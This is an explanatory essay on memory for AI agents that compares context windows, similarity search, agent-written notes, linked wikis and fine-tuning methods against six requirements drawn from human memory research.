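Wang and Sun's *Unable to Forget* (2025) provides the best evidence for the reply. They gave models a stream of entries in which new values replaced old ones, like a log in which a server's timeout keeps changing, and then asked for the latest value. As *Learning to Forget* (2026) explains, the correct answer came right before the question, so distance wasn't the problem. Accuracy still fell towards zero as old values accumulated, and each doubling lowered it by roughly the same amount. The wrong answers were usually old values. Psychologists call this *proactive interference*, and Faloon had the same trouble with his lists of digits. Wang and Sun also found that longer values made models less accurate, just as longer words make people less accurate.

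The models of 2025 therefore got confused even when they had enough room. Newer models may do much better, since MRCR v2 also requires choosing between similar items and Astra almost never fails at it. But the test has only eight similar requests, and one setting in a ten-year-old program may have been changed hundreds of times. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* cites another finding from 2025 that accuracy falls in longer texts even when the model has retrieved the right evidence, which suggests some of the difficulty comes after recall.

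The objection holds for part of the analogy. An agent doesn't need expert methods for fitting many items into a small memory, and when a question clearly identifies what it is looking for, the best models may no longer need much help finding it. The reply is stronger where nothing in the task points to the relevant fact, or where the answer depends on several facts together. Better models have narrowed the gap on questions that combine several facts, and I expect them to narrow it further, but the scores at a million tokens show that it hasn't closed. A long-lived program's changes, tickets and messages can also exceed a million tokens.

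### Long context and the six requirements

The ratings below apply to the context window alone, without stored notes or further training.

| Requirement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select what to store by its likely future use | Mostly unnecessary | The window keeps everything, but someone has to choose once the history is too large to fit |
| 2. Store it quickly and durably | Half met | Storage is immediate and lasts only as long as the session |
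| 3. Bring back the right item from present cues | Met for explicit questions, uncertain otherwise | Astra recalls almost perfectly when the question identifies the item; tests with few shared words have been harder |
| 4. Combine items into a situation model | Partly met | Models can follow changes and link facts, but make more errors with long chains at a million tokens |
| 5. Update without confusing old and new | Partly met | Old values stay beside new ones, and models in 2025 often returned the old ones |
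| 6. Improve through practice with feedback | Not met | A model can use feedback within a session, but the window carries nothing into the next |

Larger context windows can help with the third, fourth and fifth requirements only if models also get better at using them. They can't preserve anything after the session ends, and even during a long session the window can fill up. Repeated summaries lose details, so OpenAI also lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

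## Experiments on retrieval and written memory

Files outlast a session, so an agent that can write and search them is not limited to what one context window holds. Agents use five main methods, often in combination. The methods differ in who chooses what to store, when they choose, and what prompts the agent to retrieve it.

| Method | Who chooses what to store, and when | What serves as the cue |
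|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | Whoever collects the documents, before any question arrives | The wording of the question |
| Search by the agent | Also whoever collects the documents | Search terms that the agent picks and changes as it reads |
| Notes | The agent, during a task or just after it | File names and any index the agent keeps |
| Linked wiki | An agent that studies the documents between tasks | Page titles and links |
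| Offline consolidation | A model that rereads old notes and transcripts between sessions | Better notes and links, or no cue at all if the software loads the result automatically |

### Search by similarity

*Retrieval-augmented generation* is the standard way to connect a language model to a large store of documents. As Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, software first splits the documents into chunks and turns each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the software computes an embedding, finds the chunks with the most similar embeddings, and places those chunks in the model's context window.

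A common measure is *cosine similarity*:

similarity = q · d / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. As in attention, q · d is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared entries. If no entry is negative, the result ranges from 0, when no position is nonzero in both lists, to 1, when the entries of both lists are in the same proportions.

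If the three numbers in an embedding stood for invoices, repetition and mail, the question "Why are customers getting the same invoice twice?" would be (2, 2, 0).

| Stored note | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who click "pay" twice get two invoices | (2, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| How to change the logo on an invoice | (2, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| The resend job tries again if no receipt arrives in ten minutes | (0, 1, 2) | 0.32 |
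| The new mail server is slow to send receipts | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |

If the software fetches two notes, the agent reads the ones about customers clicking and about logos. If the note on the resend job had said it "can mail a customer a second invoice", its embedding would be (2, 2, 2), its similarity would be 0.82, and the agent would see it. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and capture many more associations, so a real search might find the original note. But whoever writes a note still has to anticipate the question, just as Chase and Ericsson found with human memory.

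Rajesh and colleagues also point out that the software computes each chunk's embedding separately, so it can miss an answer that depends on several chunks together. For example, the note about the slow server is relevant to invoices only when combined with the note about the resend job.

A system may also have to retrieve memories without a cue. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system in the Continual-ARC benchmark that selected six stored entries before it saw each puzzle. As a result, it loaded the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was in memory.

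### Search by the agent

An agent with ordinary file-search tools can choose its own search terms and try again. In the invoice case, a search for "invoice" would lead it to the function that sends invoices. That function passes each invoice to the mail system, which would give the agent a new cue. It could then search for "mail" and find the notice about the new server. By reading, the agent would have found the connection that the maintainer already knew. This works only if the files record every step of that connection, and if the agent keeps looking after it finds an easy fix, such as blocking the second copy.

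Giving an agent more to search doesn't always help. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that agents with other sources of context did no better on software tasks when they could also search transcripts of their earlier sessions. This is one start-up's experience, but the founder had built a product on the assumption that such searches would help, and so had good reason to hope for a better result.

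### Notes the agent writes

An agent that writes notes has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how well the company's Claude models make this choice. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, one experiment used a task from Continual Learning Bench in which the model answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, the model sees the correct one and can write notes. The next question starts a new session, and only the notes carry over.

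The most useful response to a wrong answer is to guess what went wrong, test the guess, and store the result as a rule. Later models came closer to doing this.

| Model | Notes it kept |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document, with some facts marked as checked or unconfirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed, and corrections of wrong ones |
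| Claude Opus 5 | Mostly rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering future questions |

The notes raised average scores substantially, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Opus 5 rose from 0.564 without notes to about 0.82 with them, Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838, and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. The two newest models gained less than Opus 5 because their scores without notes were already higher. All the models received the correct answer immediately after every question, which is close to ideal feedback and rare in most jobs.

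Detailed rules about what to record did not help the stronger models. When the researchers told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having notes. Telling them only that they had a memory folder worked better.

In another experiment, models played *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which players explore a map and earn badges. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had 10 files (a main file and nine others in two folders) and four badges.

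Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character. The game kept changing, so the files went out of date and the model spent more and more effort on them. In the 17 steps after it started its fourth main folder, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out, and left out anything the screen showed on every turn, such as its location and money.

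Fable 5 is a far more capable model, so better notes can't be the only reason for the extra badges. Some of its rules were also doubtful. After failing seven times to catch a Pokémon that is usually easy to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next try. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching Pokémon involves chance, so a single success is poor evidence that the timing mattered.

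### How guesses become stored facts

A mistaken note can do more damage than a mistaken thought because later sessions start from it. In part of *Pokémon Red*, the player crosses a mountain from west to east. Near the western entrance, a one-way drop returns the player to the earlier path. 机器之心 recounts that Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it recorded the mountain as finished, and a few steps later it fell down the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west. With the mistaken note in its memory, Claude fell three times, retreated to an earlier town, and never reached the next city.

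The researchers then tried offline consolidation, which Anthropic calls *dreaming*, on the same notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and revises the memories. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it can read up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store without changing the old one. The name alludes to the way sleeping brains replay recent experience, but 박정환 notes that the experiments don't show that agents remember the way brains do.

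During the review, Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. Starting with the corrected note, it crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is only one case, and the correction depended on a transcript that contradicted the note. If an agent recorded an untested guess that a slow database was causing the duplicate invoices, the transcripts might contain nothing to disprove it.

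### Notes that were once true

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when correct notes go out of date. In their main experiment, a simulated agent chose a tool for each task, and the tool that worked changed partway through without warning. *Append-only* memory kept every entry in use. The TEPA system gave each entry a key for its subject, such as the tool for a certain kind of file. When enough new evidence about the same subject contradicted an entry, TEPA moved it to an archive, where the agent's normal searches wouldn't find it.

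The researchers ran three such tests, each with 50 runs of 160 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed once the old entries were wrong.

| Test | No memory | Append-only | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Choosing a tool for real files | 0.298 | 0.203 | 0.950 |
| Following a user's preferences | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.872 |

Append-only memory was worse than none in all three. Zhou and colleagues explain when this happens with a simple inequality. Let ξ be the chance that a search returns an outdated entry, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

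ξη > b

For example, if the agent retrieves an outdated note in 80 per cent of cases and follows it in half of those, the note causes errors in 40 per cent of cases. The other notes would have to prevent at least that many errors for the memory to be worth having.

Removing an entry at the first contradiction would be too hasty, since even a good method sometimes fails. TEPA therefore estimates how reliable each entry is:

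reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Here s is the number of times the evidence has supported the entry and f the number of times it has contradicted it. After eight successes and no failures, the estimate is 9/10. TEPA retires an entry when the estimate drops below 0.3, which would then take 21 failures. A long record of success would make an outdated entry very hard to remove, so TEPA also retires any entry that has succeeded in about a third or fewer of its recent uses.

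The agents in these three tests were fixed programs. The scores show how much harm outdated notes can do if an agent trusts them, but a language model might notice that a note is old. In a separate test with a language model, each question asked for the current value of one fact. The model answered 58 per cent correctly with append-only memory, and 89 per cent with either TEPA or a method that simply overwrote each old value. On questions that required the model to link several facts, its score with TEPA fell to 4 per cent.

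A system like this would not have caught the problem with the invoices either. The new server makes the resend job harmful, but it doesn't contradict the note, which still correctly says that the job waits ten minutes for a receipt. The agent would have to work out the consequence itself.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that researchers have paid less attention to retiring memories than to collecting them, a finding Bronsdon (2026) highlights in *The State of Agent Memory*. The survey does not cover the whole field, but its extra searches for work on deleting memories and undoing changes make the imbalance more convincing.

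### Linked wikis

An agent can also organise its information between tasks. In Anthropic's largest test, Claude Opus 5 agents built a wiki from the internal files of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, hundreds of times more than a context window can hold. Over 128 sessions, the agents wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and compared claims with the original files.

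The researchers wrote 25 questions about the company and a list of criteria for good answers. As 机器之心 reports, agents using only the wiki met 13 per cent of the criteria after two building sessions and 48 per cent after 128. Agents that only searched the files met 53 per cent, and agents with both met 61 per cent. The combination also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Twenty-five questions is a small sample, and the savings have to be weighed against the tokens used to build the wiki. Still, the result suggests the wiki works better as a guide to the files than as a replacement for them.

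The wiki helped most when answers were scattered across several files. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which drew on several files, agents that consulted a wiki scored 87 per cent and those that only searched scored 73 per cent. In another legal task, where a search could usually find each answer in one file, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third, the agents were supposed to condense 10 documents totalling 115 kilobytes, but the wiki they produced ran to 68 pages and 203 kilobytes.

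The wiki's purpose also matters. In a simulated company takeover, a good report depended on the exact terms of contracts, but the instructions for building the wiki didn't mention them. Several agents wrote to a shared table of terms and overwrote each other's entries. A report based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the researchers were looking for. Claude then reviewed the failures, rewrote the instructions and rebuilt the wiki with a separate page for each contract, quoting its terms word for word. Coverage improved, but only after the agents had seen what the task required. By contrast, the waiter JC could concentrate on dishes and seats from the start because the task was the same at every dinner.

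### A situation model outside the language model

Rajesh and colleagues' Generative Semantic Workspace has a stricter format than a wiki page, which can hold any text. The format resembles the situation models psychologists describe. For each passage, a language model lists the people and organisations involved, their roles and current states, what they do to one another, and when and where. If police arrest a man named Miller for robbery, his role is "criminal" and his state changes from free to captured. The system also records questions that the event raises, such as when his trial will be.

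A second step combines this list with what the system already has. If Cₙ is the nth passage, Wₙ the list drawn from it and Mₙ the workspace afterwards, then

P(Mₙ | C₀, …, Cₙ) = Σ P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁, Wₙ) P(Mₙ₋₁ | C₀, …, Cₙ₋₁) P(Wₙ | Cₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible versions of Mₙ₋₁ and Wₙ. From right to left, the three terms are the probability of a list given the passage, of the old workspace given everything before it, and of the new workspace given those two. The last of these doesn't include the earlier passages themselves, so the system can't use a detail from them that it failed to extract at the time. To answer a question, the system finds the people or things the question mentions, writes a short summary of each from the workspace, and gives the most relevant summaries to a language model.

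Rajesh and colleagues tested it on the *Episodic Memory Benchmark*, which Huet, Houidi and Rossi introduced in 2025. The benchmark consists of artificial books in which the same people, places and dates recur in different combinations. One version has 200 chapters, about 103,000 tokens and 686 questions, and an answer may draw on up to 17 chapters.

One question requires listing every place and date at which a character named Carter Stewart presented at a scientific conference. In one chapter, an unnamed man walks into the Metropolitan Museum of Art, remembers the date when he sees a clock, and later hears Stewart speak. To answer correctly, a system has to connect the man's location and date to Stewart. One rival system missed this location and gave two fabricated ones. A second retrieved the right chapters along with many irrelevant ones, and the language model then gave three fabricated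 locations.

The workspace scored 0.85 on the 200 chapters and 0.773 on a version ten times as long, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong answers. On the questions that drew on the most chapters, it found up to 20 per cent more of the correct items than the next best system. It also gave the language model about half as much text as the system with the next shortest input.

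These results are good evidence that connecting facts in advance helps with questions about scattered events. But the benchmark's books come from templates that specify a date, a place, a person and what happened, and the workspace records much the same things. The unwritten rule about quarter-ends has no obvious place in that format. The workspace's list of open questions may be its most promising feature for workplace knowledge. If an agent that read about the new mail server recorded the question "What depends on quick receipts?", it might find the resend job before any customer complained.

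### Is retrieval a learned skill?

Steve Faloon's memory for digits depended on retrieval methods he had practised for months. If retrieval is also a skill for AI agents, agents with the same notes should differ in how well they use them, and training should improve their performance.

Anthropic's study supports the first prediction. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses explicitly, its score almost doubled. Its weights hadn't changed, so it already had the necessary ability and wasn't using it. But the instruction changed two habits at once, so better retrieval may account for only part of the gain.

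The evidence on training is weaker because later models use notes better but are also better at almost everything else. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could train two copies of one model, give only one practice at keeping and using notes, and then test both in an unfamiliar setting.

Even if training does produce the skill, agents acquire it differently from Faloon, who improved through his own practice and whose method worked only for digits. An agent's note-taking habits come mainly from training before it starts work, and they can apply anywhere. Those habits won't improve over a year on the billing program unless the agent also learns how to use its notes there. Fable 5 did a little of this by keeping rules for using its memory in its main file.

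### A search index and a retrieval structure

A search index and Faloon's retrieval structure both connect cues to stored information, but Faloon could go through his fixed cues in order, so he would notice if a group was missing. A search index only responds to the agent's query. It returns the best matches even if the agent should have searched for something else, and the results don't show that an important note exists under another description.

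Agents' closest equivalent to Faloon's fixed cues is a short file that the software loads at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, which lists what the model has stored and where. The agent sees this part of the file without having to think of looking for it. A one-line warning there that mail faults can cause duplicate invoices could be enough to solve the billing problem.

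But only a few such lines fit. They take up space in every session, a mistake in them affects every session, and Claude Code's documentation warns that models follow long instruction files less reliably. Someone also has to foresee which warnings will matter, which the maintainer didn't have to do if Gobet is right about how experts acquire their patterns. Written memory can describe such a pattern, but the agent still has to read the description and recognize that it applies.

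### Written memory and the six requirements

These ratings assume an agent that can search files, write notes and consolidate them between sessions, with no change to its weights.

| Requirement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select what to store by its likely future use | Partly met | Recent models keep plans and tested rules, but can miss what matters if they don't know the purpose |
| 2. Store it quickly and durably | Met for anything written down | Files outlast the session, but contain nothing that nobody recorded |
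| 3. Bring back the right item from present cues | Partly met | Searches work when the question or the files provide a trail; a few lines can load without a cue |
| 4. Combine items into a situation model | Partly met | Wikis and the Generative Semantic Workspace help with scattered facts, mostly of kinds their builders anticipated |
| 5. Update without confusing old and new | Partly met | Agents can retire notes that new evidence contradicts, but may miss changes that alter what a true note implies |
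| 6. Improve through practice with feedback | Partly met | Notes raised scores on a series of related questions with immediate feedback; slower, less certain feedback is a harder test |

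## Experiments on fine-tuning a model to know a setting

An agent with good notes still has to find and read the right one. Fine-tuning could remove that step. If the model's weights contained the billing program's history, the model might connect a report of duplicate invoices to the mail server without a search, just as the maintainer can.

### What training on a document changes

During training, software runs the model on a text and checks how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The *loss* for a token is

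ℓ = −ln p

where p is that probability. The loss is 0 when p is 1, and it grows as p falls. Suppose the text is "The new server sends receipts after fifteen minutes", and the model gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.02. The loss is then 3.9, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce it:

W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W)

Here W is the list of weights, and the *gradient* ∇ℓ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Subtracting the gradient moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. After one step, the probability of "fifteen" might be 0.04 and the loss 3.2.

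Training steps have to be small because the same weights hold everything else the model can do, so one pass over a company's documents changes little. Repeating the documents lowers the loss further, but mainly teaches the model to predict a word such as "fifteen" after the exact words that precede it in the text. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues trained a small add-on to a model on raw text until the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but it did poorly on questions that asked for anything other than reproduction.

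Models learn common facts well because the internet states them in many ways. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. But a company may have written down a fact about its own systems, such as the resend job's ten-minute wait, only once.

### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, researchers named a surprising failure the *reversal curse*. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" often failed to name the director of "A Journey through Time". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the term applies only when the reversed statement follows from the original.

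Under standard training, models still struggle to reverse a fact they have seen in only one direction, but there are now ways around this. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on most facts in both directions and a few in only one. Models trained only to predict the next token scored close to zero when asked to reverse those few. Gemma-3 4B reached 45 per cent on facts about fictional celebrities when its training also included filling in missing words. Its accuracy fell to zero if the missing words never included the name at the start of the fact.

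Measurements of the models' internal activity suggested that the models had stored each direction as a separate entry, though the tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found that training on both orders largely removes the failures. It attributes the failures to the order of the words, since the models did understand how the relations reverse.

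Models are much more flexible with facts in their context window than with facts learned through fine-tuning. This matters for the billing program because a fault report starts with the effect, while the program's documents probably go from cause to effect. For example, they may say that if no receipt arrives, the job sends the invoice again.

### Rewriting the documents before training

Early attempts to add facts to a model after its main training, known as *knowledge injection*, had mixed results. Some researchers tried to find and edit the weights that held a single fact. Others trained models on paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues report that a 2024 study using paraphrased Wikipedia articles found no consistent improvement.

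Yang and colleagues got better results by making the new text more varied. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how each pair and each group of three are related. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, which gives the model far more to write about than plain paraphrasing does.

The researchers applied EntiGraph to 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens about these texts, or 350 for each original token, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, on the result. They then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the texts. Its accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent, whereas training on the original texts lowered it below 39.5 per cent.

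Rewriting adds no new facts, but it can spell out connections. If a document says that the resend job waits for receipts and that the new server is slow to send them, a passage about the job and the server could say that the server will trigger the job. Yang and colleagues model the growth in accuracy as

accuracy ≈ p + C(1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here t is the amount of generated text, p is the share of connections that the documents already state, and C limits how much deduction can add. Each group k makes up a share μₖ of the connections that can be added, and each new piece of text has a chance aₖ of including any given connection in that group. If aₖ is 0.01, 100 pieces of text will cover about 63 per cent of the group and 200 will cover 87 per cent, so returns diminish. The formula fits the results closely, but it is flexible enough to fit many curves. More usefully, it implies that rewriting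 the documents can't add anything that doesn't follow from them, such as the unwritten rule about quarter-ends.

EntiGraph also relates only items within the same document, and the notice about the server is probably in a different document from the job description. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the trained model compared two articles that no training text had discussed together. Models can therefore make some such connections themselves, but we can't tell from one example how often they do.

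In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model propose study strategies for each document, such as building a timeline or quizzing itself, and then write text using each one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words of this text and compared the results with those from other training material. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on obscure trivia and on companies' financial reports.

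| Training material | Trivia | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, with a description of the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the right documents in context | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On trivia questions, the trained model did as well as the untrained model did when given the documents. However, the trivia came from Wikipedia, which the model had already seen in its original training. Active Reading may have worked partly by making old knowledge easier to recall, which would help less with a company's private files.

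Variety seems to explain much of the gain. Generated question-answer pairs covered slightly more of the trivia answers than Active Reading did, but they were more alike, and the model learned less from them.

Rewriting gives a model several cues for the same fact, a redundancy that experts also need, according to the theory of long-term working memory. The separate entries for each direction of a fact suggest that a model needs several cues too. But the waiter JC made his connections within seconds and chose them for a use he could foresee, whereas EntiGraph needed hundreds of generated tokens for each original one. In Active Reading, describing the test to the model helped with trivia but not with finance.

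### Trained caches

The add-on that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained leaves the model's weights unchanged. As a model processes text, it saves each token's keys and values in a *cache* to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and for Llama 70B it takes up 84 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. The add-on, called a *Cartridge*, is a much smaller cache. Training adjusts its keys and values until the model responds as if the whole text were in its context window.

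To make a Cartridge that handles more than repetition, the researchers had the model hold conversations with itself about short passages. Training then compares the model's predictions with the passage in context to its predictions with only the Cartridge, and reduces the difference:

D = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) is the probability of token v with the passage, Q(v) is its probability with the Cartridge, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If "fifteen" has a probability of 0.9 and "ten" 0.1 with the passage, but each has 0.5 with the Cartridge, D is 0.37. D is 0 when the two sets of predictions agree. On a translation test, this method scored 33.5, while training on the same conversations with the ordinary loss scored 24.9.

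Cartridges matched the quality of having the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. They also allowed 26.4 times as many tokens per second when serving many users. One Cartridge held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, although the model's context window held only 128,000 tokens. With two separately made Cartridges, the model could answer questions about both texts, so a company might train one for each of its systems.

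### Models that write their own training data

Steve Faloon improved his way of memorising digits by seeing which lists he got right. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model similar feedback about how it studies. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes several sets of implications. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set, then ask each copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. They train the original model to write more text like the set whose copy scored best.

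| Qwen2.5-7B trained on | One passage, % correct | 200 passages, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The original text | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The text and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The text and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The text and implications after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of practice, the small model wrote slightly better training material for itself than a much larger model did. But SEAL needs questions with known answers for each practice passage, and each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds. A company would have to write such questions about the billing program or find a substitute, such as past faults with known causes.

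### Training while reading

In *test-time training*, a model updates its weights as it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) limited a model's attention to the latest 8,000 tokens, so older text could affect it only through changes in the weights. The model took one training step for every 1,000 tokens. Its original training had optimized it to predict well after such updates. On books of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next token slightly better than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast.

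Its memory for details was poor. When researchers hid a pass-key in a text of 128,000 tokens, the model found it 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent with full attention. The model could attend to only the latest 8,000 tokens, about 6 per cent of such a text. In shorter texts its score rose in line with the share it could attend to, so it apparently found the key only when it didn't need the updated weights. The updates helped it predict what kind of text would come next, but the maintainer also has to remember exact details, such as the ten-minute wait.

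### Nested learning and sleep

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposed storing information in parts of a model that update at different rates. Attention responds to every new token, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A *continuum memory system* adds blocks of weights that change at intermediate rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, so the slower block keeps information longer.

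Google researchers have since added a "sleep" phase, which Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced in October 2026. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe how it works:

1. When a fast block is due for an update, the software calculates the change but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a few new weights to the next slower block. It trains only these, until the model with the updated fast block makes much the same predictions as the old model.
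3. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier sleep phases added to the fast block.
4. In a stage called dreaming, the model writes its own training texts and learns which kinds improve it, much as in SEAL. It also mixes in unrelated knowledge at random, in the hope of finding new connections.

This process changes the model's weights, unlike the "dreaming" that Anthropic uses to revise written notes. On SEAL's test, the full system scored 48.9 per cent for one passage and 46.2 per cent for 200, while SEAL scored 46.7 and 43.2. Without its own dreaming, the system scored 35.7 and 36.2, so most of the benefit again came from generating better training text.

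The consolidation steps mattered more when the model had to learn one thing after another. Behrouz and colleagues taught models to translate Manchu and Kalamang in sequence. A version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as it had when learning each language separately. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained, and ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges each did even worse on at least one language.

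These results on small models are promising, but a workplace involves far more than two lessons. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), Lee and colleagues describe another kind of sleep, in which a model turns its recent context into temporary weights before clearing that context. They tested it only on artificial tasks designed to require the cleared information.

### Forgetting, and what reduces it

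*Catastrophic forgetting* happens when training on new material damages what a model learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it didn't collapse.

Keeping new knowledge in separate weights can help preserve what a model already knows. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Cartridges with *LoRA*, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers. As they made the LoRA add-on larger, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent. With Cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3. Tandon and colleagues kept some layers fixed to protect older knowledge, and the sleep system trains new weights without changing the old ones in the slower block. Over ten years, however, a system that keeps adding weights could run out of room.

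Another remedy is to mix in text from the model's original training. Lin and colleagues found that training a model on 16 times as many documents made it much worse at recalling facts from the first set. A higher learning rate let the model hold more new facts but damaged its other abilities. Adding a large amount of ordinary training text restored those abilities and, for reasons that aren't clear, the recall of the new facts.

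Some of the errors looked more like mixing up facts than forgetting them. When asked who had won an award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year according to the same document. Faloon made similar mix-ups between lists.

These experiments mostly test whether a model can add facts without losing others. If the old mail server were replaced, the model would instead have to stop using the old receipt times when working on today's faults, but still remember them when someone asks about last year's.

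### Comparison with reading the documents

Yang and colleagues compared EntiGraph training with retrieval on the same questions. Llama 3 8B scored 56.2 per cent after training alone, 60.4 with retrieval alone, and 62.6 with both. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the gain from training alone as 80 per cent of the gain from having the documents available.

That figure depends on Llama being poor at using the articles it retrieved. Retrieval found the right article for more than 99 per cent of the questions, but Llama still often answered wrongly. GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent without the articles and 86.1 per cent with the right one in its context window. In Active Reading's finance results, scores were also higher when the model had the documents, especially on questions that require reasoning.

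Training costs more at the start and can save money later. Making a good Cartridge for Llama 8B took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, far longer than reading the text once. If training costs T, and each question costs c with the full text and c′ with the Cartridge, training pays for itself after

T / (c − c′)

questions. Suppose training costs as much as 1,000 questions with the full text, and a question with the Cartridge costs 1/26.4 as much. The company breaks even after about 1,040 questions, provided that the text doesn't change first. When it does change, adding a note to a search index is much cheaper than training again.

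Most of these comparisons used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Leading models have since become much better at finding information in long contexts, which makes putting the text in the model's context a stronger alternative to fine-tuning. Larger models might also learn more from rewritten text, but these experiments don't show whether they would learn enough for fine-tuning to work as well.

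### Slow patterns and fast storage

Fine-tuning resembles the slow growth of a chess master's templates more than the quick filling of their slots. It needs many varied examples, its effects last, and the model can use what it learned without searching for it. The context window is more like the slots, because it can hold the details of the present case immediately. Behrouz and colleagues describe a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores the day's events quickly and the neocortex gradually extracts general knowledge from them.

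But a person doesn't need hundreds of rewritten versions to learn a chunk. A master's patterns also help with positions the master has never seen, whereas most of the tests here cover facts from the training documents. Adding EntiGraph training to retrieval gave a small gain of 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that familiarity can help even when the right text is available. A better test would be to train a model on the billing program's first nine years of faults, then compare it with an untrained copy on the tenth year's faults, giving both the same files.

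### Fine-tuning and the six requirements

These ratings assume that the agent has only its weights and the current task to work from, with no company documents to consult.

| Requirement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select what to store by its likely future use | Partly met | A model can write study material for expected questions, but describing the test in advance gave mixed results |
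| 2. Store it quickly and durably | Half met | Knowledge outlasts the session, but reliable storage takes a lot of generated text and computation |
| 3. Bring back the right item from present cues | Partly met | The model needs no search, but may fail if training didn't link the fact to a similar cue |
| 4. Combine items into a situation model | Partly met | Rewriting can state connections in advance; models reason better with the documents in context |
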